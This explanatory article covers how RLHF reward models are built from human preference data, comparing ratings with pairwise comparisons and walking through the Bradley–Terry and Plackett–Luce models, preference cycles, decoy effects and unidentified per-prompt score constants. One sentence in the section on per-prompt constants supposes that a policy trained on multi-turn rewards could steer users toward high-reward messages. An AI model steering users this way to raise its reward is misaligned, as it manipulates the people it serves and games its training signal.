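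People agreed only moderately on how much better one output was than the other, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues raised this to 0.88 by discarding outlying answers and dropping the pairs on which people remained divided. The higher figure applies only to the data they kept, and a reward model fitted to those data is trained without the pairs that divided people.

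The reward models differed little. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two outputs, the best model trained on ratings scored 93.0%. Models trained on comparisons scored 91.5% with only the winner and 92.7% with the strength of the preference as well. Training on ratings first and comparisons afterward gave 93.7%, and a further adjustment raised this to 94.1%. *HelpSteer2-Preference* concludes that the format matters less than making full use of what annotators recorded.

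The best-controlled test of agreement used paintings instead of text. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts, five for each of three genres, to judge 150 Chinese paintings both by comparison and by rating. The experts judged five aspects, such as composition and brush technique. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and aspect.

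The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but the advantage of comparisons remained when the researchers equalized the number of judgments. Part of this advantage may come from the scale, since rating 50 paintings from 1 to 5 necessarily produces many ties. The advantage tended to be larger for more subjective aspects, such as artistic conception. If the same holds for text, comparisons should help more in judging poems than in judging answers about medication doses.

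### What ratings add

Comparisons seem to be more consistent than ratings, though often only modestly so for judgments of quality. But they don't show whether the preferred output is good. Wang and colleagues let annotators answer "Neither response is valid" for pairs of very bad outputs, and left those answers out of the data. Low ratings would have recorded that both outputs were bad.

The trained reward models differ in the same way. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a model trained on ratings gives scores that mostly fall between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning of the rating scale, where 4 is a perfectly helpful output. A developer can therefore use it to discard every output that scores below 3. The best model trained on comparisons gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65, which could be interpreted only relative to the scores of other outputs for the same prompt.

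Ratings also put outputs for different prompts on one scale. If M1 gets a 6 and P2 gets a 3, the developer can compare a dose answer with a poem without asking annotators to compare them directly. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that annotators apply the same standard to both.

Zhao and colleagues recommend taking the order from comparisons and the scale from ratings. They chose paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on and used these as fixed points. Two methods of turning comparisons into scores then differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.282 without the fixed points.

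Ouyang and colleagues also used both formats for InstructGPT. They trained the reward model on contractors' rankings of outputs. To evaluate their models, they had contractors rate the overall quality of outputs from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an output gave harmful advice. They had earlier asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but replaced this with the narrower questions because contractors had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text.

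### What developers ask now

Lambert reports in the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost everyone trains on pairwise data and keeps ratings as supplementary data. The interfaces vary more. ChatGPT sometimes asks users to choose between two answers. Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, also accepts ties. Anthropic used an eight-level graded comparison without ties for early versions of Claude. Research demonstrations from the institute Ai2 have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which amount to a two-point rating, and image generators commonly let users pick from several pictures.

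Annotators can also mark which words are good or bad, or write a critique. Lambert considers such feedback richer but harder to collect, and says developers don't use it much. It is hard to check how common each format is, because few developers publish human preference data and explain how they collected it. Lambert calls this the most opaque part of training after pretraining, and names Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the best public examples.

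Developers who collect graded comparisons usually still reduce each one to a chosen and a rejected output before training. An answer on an eight-level scale can carry three bits of information, and the reduced version carries at most one. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, a newly trained reward model scored 1.2 points lower on RewardBench when training ignored the strength of preference.

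## How the Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into scores

Once a developer has reduced every answer to a chosen and a rejected output, the data are a list of wins and losses, while the reward model has to give each output a number. Nearly all of RLHF connects the two with the *Bradley–Terry model*. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s as a way of scoring tournaments. For a prompt x and two outputs y and y′, it assumes that

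P(y beats y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The formula works like a raffle. An output with score r has e^r tickets, and one ticket drawn at random from both outputs' tickets decides the winner. An output with a score of ln 3 (about 1.1) has three tickets and an output with a score of 0 has one, so the first wins three times in four. Adding the same constant to both scores multiplies both ticket counts by the same factor and leaves the win probabilities unchanged, so only the difference between the scores matters.

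| Gap between the scores | Chance that the higher-scoring output wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

Thurstone's older model has the same structure with a slightly different curve. In his model, the score gap that produces a 90–10 split is about 5 times the gap that produces a 60–40 split, compared with about 5.4 times in the Bradley–Terry model. The choice of curve matters much less than the models' shared assumption that each output has a single score.

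### The training loss

Developers look for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into a quantity to minimize:

loss = − Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

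Here y⁺ is the chosen output, y⁻ is the rejected one, and the sum is over all comparisons. A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen output is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind.

Training lowers the loss in small steps. Let p be the probability that the model currently gives to the choice the annotator made. Differentiating the loss shows that one step raises the winner's score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers the loser's score by the same amount. Suppose the reward model scores the correct dose answer M1 at 0.2 and the evasive M2 at 0.8, and an annotator chooses M1. The model gave that choice a probability of 35%, so 1 − p is 0.65. With a step size of 0.1, M1 rises to about 0.26 and M2 falls to about 0.74. If M1 had already been 3 points ahead, each score would have moved by only 0.005. (Chess ratings work the same way, which is why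 beating a much weaker player earns almost nothing.)

This calculation treats the two scores as numbers that can be adjusted directly. In a real reward model, the training step changes the network's parameters, which also changes the scores of other outputs.

When annotators disagree about a pair, their choices push the gap in opposite directions. The pushes balance when the predicted probability that an output wins equals the share of comparisons it won. If M1 wins three out of four, its odds of winning are 3 to 1, so the best gap is ln 3. With only one comparison, there is no opposing push, so the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows. Most preference datasets hold one comparison per pair, so the gap a real reward model learns depends on the rest of the data and on when the developer stops training.

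### Predicting a comparison that nobody made

Suppose annotators compared outputs A and B four times, and A won three. B also won three out of four against C. Nobody has compared A with C.

Each gap is ln 3, so if C's score is 0, B's is 1.1 and A's is 2.2. In raffle terms, C has one ticket, B has three and A has nine. The model therefore predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time.

This prediction assumes that each output has the same score in every comparison and that the odds depend only on the gap between scores. Gaps add along a chain of comparisons, so the odds multiply. If A beats B 3 to 1 and B beats C 3 to 1, A should beat C 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Thurstone's curve would give 91%. Without the assumption of a single score, the same data allow very different answers. For example, each annotator might have a fixed ranking, with the 3-to-1 splits coming from disagreement between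 annotators. If half of them rank the outputs A-B-C, a quarter B-C-A and a quarter C-A-B, both splits hold, but A beats C only 50% of the time. If the two smaller groups instead rank them B-A-C and A-C-B, both splits still hold, but A beats C every time.

Psychologists have tested weaker versions of the assumption. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires only that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least half the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires A to beat C at least as often as the favorite wins in the more lopsided of the other two pairs, which here means at least 75% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model implies both. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, a paper on choices between gambles, cites a review by Rieskamp and colleagues that found little evidence that people violate the weak version but plenty that they violate the strong one.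 If judgments of text are similar, it is fairly safe to predict that A would usually beat C, but much less safe to predict that it would do so 90% of the time.

### Cycles

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. The three grandchildren who ranked the birthday poems in rotating order would produce these results.

The best fit gives all three outputs the same score. At the best fit, each output's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number, or adjusting the scores could still lower the loss. Each output won half of its comparisons, which is what equal scores predict. But the model predicts 50% for every individual pair, when the correct figure is 67%. The scores are also the same as they would be for three outputs that everyone found equally good, so training a policy on them would not push it to change the relative probabilities of the three.

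*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an exact test for whether any set of scores can reproduce a table of win rates. Such scores exist if and only if the logarithms of the pairwise odds sum to zero around every loop of compared outputs. In the cycle above, the sum is 3 × ln 2, or about 2.1. In the earlier chain, the sum would be zero if A beat C 90% of the time, since ln 3 + ln 3 − ln 9 = 0. At 75%, it would be about 1.1, and no scores could fit all three pairs exactly.

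A developer may only need the scores to put the majority's choice first in each pair. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. But the standard loss doesn't necessarily find them. Xing constructs an example in which every majority agrees with the ranking A-B-C and the fitted scores still put B above A. In round numbers, with 100 comparisons of each pair:

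| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 | 0.99 |
| B | 40 | – | 88 | 128 | 1.10 |
| C | 40 | 12 | – | 52 | 0 |

When annotators compare every pair equally often, ranking the outputs by score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins. B scores higher than A despite its losses to A because it wins so many of its comparisons with the weakest output.

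### Do people's preferences really form cycles?

A recorded cycle is weak evidence of intransitive preferences by itself, because someone who finds three outputs equally good and picks at random will produce one a quarter of the time. Two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on the study *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, criticized its use of an index of intransitivity that was not based on a model of choice. They reclassified the participants using two models of how a person with transitive preferences might choose inconsistently. According to *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, violations of transitivity are relatively rare in human and animal data.

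For chatbots, the best evidence comes from Xing's analysis of 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models, which excluded ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes. Xing split the log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% in votes simulated from the Bradley–Terry model. Only 0.8% of the simulations produced a remainder that large, so the cycles are probably real.

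They are also small. After a correction for noise, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits per vote, compared with 0.08 bits in the two-times-in-three cycle, about sixty times as much. The votes came from many people with many prompts, and combining them can create cycles that no individual's preferences contain. This analysis compares whole language models, so cycles among outputs for a single prompt could be larger or smaller.

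*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that cycles in annotation typically appear as clusters of inconsistent labels on similar prompts and outputs. The paper keeps the Bradley–Terry model as an approximation, and corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. This makes sense if the cycles are mistakes, but it would also remove cycles that reflect real preferences.

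Some of the cyclic data in this literature are artificial. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) takes outputs rated on several criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, and constructs cycles by switching criteria from one pair to the next. A person who judged one pair of poems by warmth and another by wit could produce a cycle the same way, but the dataset doesn't show how often this happens.

### When the alternatives change the judgment

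Giving each output a single score also assumes that its appeal doesn't depend on the other options. The classic counterexample is the *decoy effect*. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the experimental design, which Huber and colleagues introduced in 1982. One group chooses between two comparable brands. A second group also sees a third brand, the decoy, which is clearly worse than one of the two but not clearly worse than the other. The second group is more likely to choose the brand that is clearly better than the decoy, even though the decoy adds no information about that brand.

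*DeepHalo* (2026) represents such effects by giving each option an intrinsic value plus adjustments for the other options present. The Bradley–Terry model keeps only the intrinsic value. A pairwise comparison includes only two outputs, but one can still affect what an annotator notices about the other. The dangerous answer, M3, gives a dose ten times higher than the one in M1, the best answer, and an annotator who sees the mismatch may look up the right dose. Next to M2, an evasive answer that gives no dose, M3 may simply look more helpful. M3 would then do badly against M1 and well against M2, and its score would depend on which of them it was compared with more often.

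Xing shows that uneven attention of this kind is enough to create cycles, even if everyone would agree on one ranking after careful thought. A 50–50 split can also mean either that two outputs are equally good or that they differ in a way most people fail to notice. The Bradley–Terry model gives them equal scores in both cases.

### Dropping the single score

Several methods replace the score with a function that takes two outputs and estimates how likely one is to beat the other. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes such a function, which can represent cycles because it does not have to be a difference between two scores. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part.

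Without scores, no output has the highest reward, so the policy needs a different goal. In Nash Learning from Human Feedback, the goal is a policy that no other policy can beat in more than half of comparisons, apart from the effect of a KL penalty. In Xing's example, this policy would always choose A, which wins a majority against each of the others. In the symmetrical cycle, it would choose A, B and C with equal probability.

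*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) makes a similar proposal and tests it in a simulation. With two options, ordinary RLHF gave nearly all the probability to the one that the majority preferred. With a third option added, RLHF gave nearly all of it to the other original option. The proposed method chose the majority's favorite both times.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that the Nash approach is pessimistic because it optimizes against the worst possible opponent. Their method starts from one output and repeatedly moves to another, favoring outputs that people prefer to the current one and to which the reference model assigns high probability. The policy gives each output a probability equal to how often this process visits it in the long run. They prove that both methods give the same policy as RLHF when score differences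 fully describe the preferences, and nearly the same policy when the cyclic part of the preferences is small.

The small cyclic remainder in the Arena votes suggests that the difference may often be small. These methods also reproduce the annotators' choices, including their mistakes. If a cycle arose because people overlooked a dangerous dose in some pairings, a model that represents the cycle accurately still won't show which answer is better.

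### Scores from short rankings

The *Plackett–Luce model* extends the raffle to rankings. One ticket decides first place, and the winner's remaining tickets leave the draw. Another ticket then decides second place, and so on. For three outputs, the probability of the order A-B-C is

e^r(A) / ( e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C) ) × e^r(B) / ( e^r(B) + e^r(C) )

With nine tickets for A, three for B and one for C, the probability of drawing A first and B second, with A's tickets removed after the first draw, is 9/13 × 3/4, or about 52%. For two outputs, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

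A developer can fit scores to whole rankings with this formula, or split each ranking into pairs and use the ordinary loss, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that splitting converges to the right answer if rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and the reward is a weighted sum of known features, even though the pairs from one ranking are not independent. Under the Plackett–Luce model, A finishes ahead of B exactly as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, whatever other outputs are in the ranking. The pairs therefore lead to the correct score gaps, and their dependence affects only the precision of the estimate.

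The full likelihood is more efficient, meaning its estimates vary less when there are many rankings. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues with up to 500 rankings of four or nine outputs, both methods converged, but the full likelihood had smaller errors, especially with nine outputs. Their guarantee for a limited number of rankings is worse for the full likelihood, but they think this is because their proof is loose.

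All of this assumes that the Plackett–Luce model is correct, and near-duplicates can make it badly wrong. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, give the example of guessing someone's favorite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" should each win half the time. Adding "feline" as a third option should split the cat lovers and leave "dog" at a half. But if the three options have equal scores, the model predicts that "dog" falls to a third. The error comes from assuming *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that the ratio between two options' chances stays the same whatever other options are available.

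Xu and colleagues show how this can affect a reward model. Asked "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", GPT-3.5 tended to give a brief answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. When the training data compared one answer of each kind and a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's, the reward model learned to prefer it too. When each choice was among one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the reward model learned to prefer GPT-3.5's.

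Suppose annotators choose among three informative answers and one brief one. If 60% prefer informative answers and pick among the three at random, each informative answer wins 20% of the time and the brief one wins 40%, so the model gives the brief answer a higher score. The same happens with any majority below 75%.

Asking annotators for full rankings helps here. If 60% of them put the brief answer last and 40% put it first, splitting the rankings into pairs gives the correct 40% chance that the brief answer beats an informative one. The full Plackett–Luce likelihood, though more efficient, gets the order right but estimates the chance at 29%. Xu and colleagues also say that the flaw is not pronounced with ordinary pairwise data, which is a practical argument for comparing two outputs at a time.

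### What the model learns when the assumption fails

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of assuming that true scores exist. Each record has a prompt, a winner and a loser, and the records imply a win rate for every pair that appears in the data. The paper examines when a single set of scores can reproduce all those win rates, and what training produces when none can.

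They prove that scores can reproduce the win rates if, for each prompt, the winner and the loser come from separate, independent draws. The score of an output is then the logarithm of how often it is drawn as a winner divided by how often it is drawn as a loser. Suppose a developer takes every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one, without asking any annotator:

| Output | Share of the strong model's answers | Share of the weak model's answers | Score |
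|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 70% | 20% | ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 |
| M2 | 20% | 30% | ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.41 |
| M3 | 10% | 50% | ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 |

M1 appears as the winner over M2 with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and as the loser with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The odds that M1 beats M2 are therefore 5.25 to 1, and the logarithm of 5.25 is 1.66, the gap between their scores. The scores fit the comparisons perfectly, but they measure how typical an output is of the strong model, and so reflect quality only to the extent that the strong model's typical answers are better.

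In human comparisons, the winner and loser usually aren't drawn independently, because an annotator sees two outputs and picks the winner. Such data can still fit the Bradley–Terry model. The converse half of the theorem guarantees only that if scores fit the win rates, some dataset with independent draws would have the same win rates; the actual data need not have been drawn that way. Pukdee and colleagues suggest being wary when the winner and loser are strongly dependent, for instance when someone makes the winner by editing the loser. Such dependence is a reasonable warning sign, but it doesn't by itself show that the model is wrong.

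When no scores fit the win rates exactly, training finds the closest set. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the standard loss equals a constant plus an average, over pairs, of the KL divergence between the actual win rate and the predicted one. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so an error on a frequently compared pair raises the loss more than the same error on a rare pair.

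This weighting can decide which output scores highest. In the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three, the scores are equal if annotators compare all three pairs equally often. If they compare A with B ten times as often as either of the other pairs, the best fit gives A a score of 0.59, C 0.29 and B 0. The model then predicts that A beats C 57% of the time, although C wins two times in three. With the same preferences, B would score highest if annotators instead compared B with C ten times as often as either of the other pairs.

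Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on synthetic data with 16 possible outputs per prompt. They generated comparisons from known scores, then made a second version by adding up to 20 three-way cycles for each prompt. They balanced the cycles so that the closest Bradley–Terry fit stayed the same, then trained a small neural network on each version.

| Training comparisons | Error in scores, no cycles | Error in scores, with cycles | Error in win rates, no cycles | Error in win rates, with cycles |
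|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

As the theorem predicts, the network approached the same scores with and without cycles. The researchers designed the cycles to leave the scores unchanged, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how far real preferences depart from the model. With a thousand times more data, the error in the predicted win rates fell by more than half without cycles but by only about a third with them. Most of the error that remained with cycles came from the cyclic part of the preferences, which no set of scores can represent, even with more comparisons.

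## What stays undetermined when few pairs are compared

Even when the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences perfectly, the scores can remain undetermined because annotators compared too few pairs, or the wrong ones. We can see this in the *comparison graph*, which has a point for each output and a line between any two outputs that annotators compared.

In the toy example, the graph has six points and two lines. It has four islands: M1 with M2, P1 with P2, and M3 and P3 each alone, because nobody compared them with anything.

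### Ford's condition

In 1957, Lester Ford published the classical test for whether comparisons determine the scores. In this test, each comparison is an arrow from the winning output to the losing one. The comparisons determine one set of finite scores, up to a constant added to all of them, if and only if a chain of arrows leads from every output to every other.

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains two ways the fit can fail. If annotators never compared one group of outputs with the rest, there is no basis for rating the two groups against each other. If one group won every comparison with the rest, doubling the Bradley–Terry strength of every output in that group leaves the predicted probabilities within the group unchanged and makes each recorded win over the others more probable. Every further doubling improves the fit again, so no best fit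 exists.

| Recorded results | Best-fitting scores |
|---|---|
| M1 beats M2 in 3 of 4, M2 beats M3 in 3 of 4 | M1 2.2, M2 1.1, M3 0 |
| M1 beats M2 in 3 of 4, nobody compares M3 | M1 is 1.1 above M2, M3 can be anywhere |
| M1 beats M2 in 3 of 4, M2 beats M3 in 4 of 4 | M1 is 1.1 above M2, M3 is infinitely far below |

More data of the same kind won't help in the middle row, because comparisons within separate groups can't rank an item in one group against an item in another, however many there are (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021, *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*).

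The condition can be met only if some judgments contradict others. An annotator who ranks nine outputs supplies all 36 pairwise comparisons, which draws a line between every two outputs, but no arrow leads to the top output because it never lost. With one comparison per pair, the data can meet the condition only if they contain a cycle. Otherwise, annotators have to judge the same pairs repeatedly and sometimes disagree. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses a simpler condition, sufficient but not necessary, that the graph is connected and each output has beaten every output it was compared with at least once. If the better output in a pair wins three times in four, ten comparisons still have a 6% chance of all going the same way, which would violate this simpler condition.

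### Why RLHF data fail the test

Public rankings of chatbots have far more data per item than reward modeling does. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites a Chatbot Arena dataset with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each model. In reward modeling, a prompt-output pair typically appears in only one comparison, so N prompt-output pairs have N/2 comparisons among them. Connecting them all would take at least N − 1 comparisons, so N/2 is too few, whichever outputs the developer chooses to compare.

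InstructGPT's short rankings put more lines on each prompt, but none between prompts. Its 33,000 prompts formed at least 33,000 islands.

Two options that are compared once, and never with anything else, also fail Ford's condition, so the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) shows how this hurts predictions. It constructs an example in which one option has a substantial chance of appearing in only one comparison, and if it wins, the standard fit gives it an infinite score. Suppose the option would win 60% of the time against the same opponent. A model that predicts 99.9% has an average loss of 2.76 on new comparisons of that pair, while a model that predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69.

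In practice, early stopping or some other form of regularization keeps the reward gap between the two responses finite, but it also determines the gap's size. If the training loss includes a penalty of c/2 times the squared gap, the gap that minimizes the loss after one win is 1.6 for c = 0.1 and 3.4 for c = 0.01. The same single comparison therefore gives a predicted win rate of 84% or 97%, depending on c.

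### A free constant for every prompt

Now suppose annotators had compared every pair of outputs for each prompt many times. The islands would be dense, but there would still be no lines between them. Take any reward model r and any function b(x) of the prompt alone, and define r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x). For every comparison,

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + b(x) − r(x, y⁻) − b(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

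The Bradley–Terry likelihood depends only on the difference in reward between the two responses compared, so reward functions r and r′ that differ by a constant for each prompt fit the data equally well. This holds for any number of comparisons, as long as each one is between responses to the same prompt. A developer with 33,000 prompts can change 33,000 constants independently without affecting the fit.

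Training the policy is insensitive to this freedom. With r′ in place of r, the objective becomes

E [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + E [ b(x) ]

The developer chooses the prompts, so the last term is the same for every policy and cannot change which one is best. The same follows from the exact solution, because adding b(x) multiplies the weight of every output for that prompt by exp(b(x)/β), and this factor cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one. When M1, M2 and M3 had scores of 1, 0 and −1, the best policy gave them 78%, 17% and 4%. Adding 5 to each score, which makes them 6, 5 and 4, leaves these percentages unchanged.

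The argument holds only if the constant is the same for all outputs of a prompt. In the first section, changing only M3's reward, which the original two comparisons also permit, raised M3's probability from 4% to 47%. The argument also assumes that the policy does not influence the prompts. In a long conversation it does, because each answer affects what the user writes next. If training adds up rewards over several turns, a policy could gain by steering users toward messages with a high b(x).

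### Where the constants do harm

Trouble starts when someone compares scores from different prompts. Suppose annotators have also compared M3 with the other dose answers, and two reward models agree on every gap within a prompt:

| Output | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| M1 (correct dose) | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| M2 (evasive) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| M3 (dangerous dose) | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| P1 (warm poem) | 0.8 | −0.2 |
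| P2 (joking poem) | −0.2 | −1.2 |

A developer might keep only the outputs that score above zero, either to build a training set or to block bad answers. Using model A, the developer would keep M1, M2 and P1, while using model B would keep all three dose answers, including the dangerous one, and discard both poems. No comparison of two answers to the same prompt could show which model to prefer.

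*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also points out that a single Bradley–Terry score is not a probability that an output is correct, and recommends an extra calibration layer to turn scores into probabilities for uses such as safety filters. If the layer's only input is the score, it can correct for a constant added to all scores, but not for one that differs between prompts. To correct for that, it would also need the prompt, or the score of a known output for the same prompt.

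The constants can even affect choices within a prompt if a developer combines several reward models. A cautious developer might use the lowest score that any model gives, so that an output scores well only if every model scores it well. Suppose one reward model gives M1 a 1 and M3 a 2, and a second gives M1 a 1 and M3 a −2. The lowest scores are 1 for M1 and −2 for M3, so M1 is chosen. Adding 5 to both of the second model's scores fits its training data equally well, but the lowest scores are then 1 for M1 and 2 for M3, so M3, the dangerous answer, is chosen.

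*Helping or Herding?* (2023) identifies this problem and fixes it by adding a small penalty on ( r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) )² to the training loss, which pulls the two scores in each comparison toward opposite sides of zero. If M1 leads M2 by 1, they end up near 0.5 and −0.5 in every reward model, so taking the lowest score across models makes sense again. But the penalty is only a convention. It centers both a pair of excellent poems and a pair of terrible ones on zero, so filtering by score across prompts still can't separate the excellent poems from the terrible ones.

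Another convention is to set one reference output's score to zero and measure the others relative to it. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, show that a poorly chosen reference spreads its uncertainty to all the other scores. Making the scores sum to zero gives the smallest total variance.

### Shared features

With so many islands, a method that estimated a separate score for each output would learn almost nothing. A reward model instead computes the score from features of the text, as sports analysts predict the strength of a new team from its players or its budget. Sun and colleagues trace the idea to work from 1973 in which the score is a weighted sum:

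r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing the prompt-output pair, and w is a list of weights that all pairs share. For language models, φ can be the *embedding*, the numbers that a network computes internally when it reads a text. A comparison now depends on w · ( φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻) ), so comparisons on thousands of prompts all help to estimate the same weights. If accurate answers beat inaccurate ones on other prompts, the weight on accuracy rises, and M3's score falls even though M3 was never compared with another output. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that ordinary RLHF depends entirely on such generalization to learn how strong a preference is.

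Features don't remove the constants, though. A feature that describes only the prompt, such as "the question is about medicine", has the same value for M1 and M2, so it cancels in the subtraction and its weight could be anything. The constants b(x) are built from such features. In a network that can't represent them, the constants are fixed by the network's design rather than by the annotators. In an ordinary network, the constants depend on the starting weights and the details of training.

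Reward gaps can also become infinite again. A large network can often be trained to predict every training comparison correctly, and doubling all its weights then improves the fit.

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained on embeddings with the Bradley–Terry loss can recover the true score differences, under assumptions about how smoothly the reward varies. Sparse comparisons can therefore be enough in principle, but the proof is a much weaker explanation of why they work in practice. The main factor in the error bound shrinks like n^(−s/(s + d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the embedding's dimension and s is a measure of smoothness. With s = 10 and d = 1,000, halving that factor takes about 10³⁰ times as many comparisons. Actual reward models do well with tens of thousands of comparisons, presumably because the differences people care about vary along far fewer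 dimensions.

### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model needs only *order consistency*, a weaker requirement than accurate win probabilities. If one prompt-output pair has a higher true reward than another, its learned reward should be higher too. Any increasing transformation of the true reward meets this requirement.

That is enough for choosing the best of several outputs, which is how they tested their models, but the usual RLHF objective also depends on the gaps between scores. Tripling the scores of 1, 0 and −1 for the dose answers preserves their order but raises M1's probability from 78% to 97%.

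They also prove a guarantee for order consistency, but it requires very clean data. Their inequality implies that a reward model must agree with more than 98% of the annotators' choices before the theorem guarantees a better order than chance. InstructGPT's reward models agreed with about 72%.

The weaker requirement permits a simpler training method. A developer can label every chosen output 1 and every rejected output 0, train an ordinary classifier on single outputs, and use its confidence as the reward. Sun and colleagues compared this method with the Bradley–Terry loss in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and Anthropic's public datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of human annotators, with more errors on closer pairs. The classifiers generally selected better outputs, and the Bradley–Terry models did better only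 when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

### Building bridges between prompts

The Bradley–Terry model does not require both outputs to answer the same prompt, and comparisons across prompts provide information about b(x). In another experiment, Sun and colleagues randomly paired outputs from different prompts. With 40,000 simulated annotations, reward models trained on these pairs selected better outputs than models trained on same-prompt pairs, even though both kinds of model chose among outputs for the same prompt.

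The benefit of comparing outputs across prompts depended on how much the outputs for a single prompt differed. The researchers generated ten outputs per prompt and paired the two in the middle of the ranking. Training on these same-prompt pairs often produced reward models that were hardly useful, and comparisons across prompts helped a great deal. When the researchers paired the best output with the worst instead, the advantage mostly disappeared. Two randomly chosen outputs were about as close in score as the middle two, so ordinary data may resemble the middle pairs.

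A longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), attributes the gain to fewer labeling errors. Outputs for different prompts tend to differ more in quality than outputs for the same prompt, and larger differences are easier to judge. In one of its examples, simulated annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varies as much between prompts as quality does within them, the same formula gives 72.5% for pairs from different prompts.

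This explanation assumes that a comparison across prompts is no harder than a same-prompt comparison with an equal gap. That is true of the simulated annotators by construction, but people may find comparisons across prompts harder. Bansal and colleagues' annotators seemed to find them harder for summaries, though not for general requests. It is also unclear what the simulation taught, because if the reward models that simulated the annotators were trained on same-prompt comparisons, as most are, their judgments across prompts included their own arbitrary constants.

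### Measuring how well comparisons cover a task

Once outputs share features, counting islands no longer shows how much the data leave open. Pukdee and colleagues propose a measure that takes the features into account. Their *connectivity degree* is the smallest value, over all pairs of different scoring functions f and g that the reward model could represent, of

E_train [ (Δf − Δg)² ] / E_test [ (Δf − Δg)² ]

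Δf and Δg are the differences between the scores that f and g give to two outputs for the same prompt. The numerator is how much f and g disagree on the training pairs, and the denominator is how much they disagree on the test pairs, where the developer will use the reward model. If f and g agree on all the training pairs but disagree on the test pairs, the degree is zero, because the training data can't distinguish them.

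For the three dose answers, let each have its own free score and let the test include all three pairs equally often:

| Training comparisons | Connectivity degree |
|---|---|
| All three pairs, equally often | 1 |
| M1–M2 and M2–M3, equally often | 0.5 |
| M1–M2 only | 0 |

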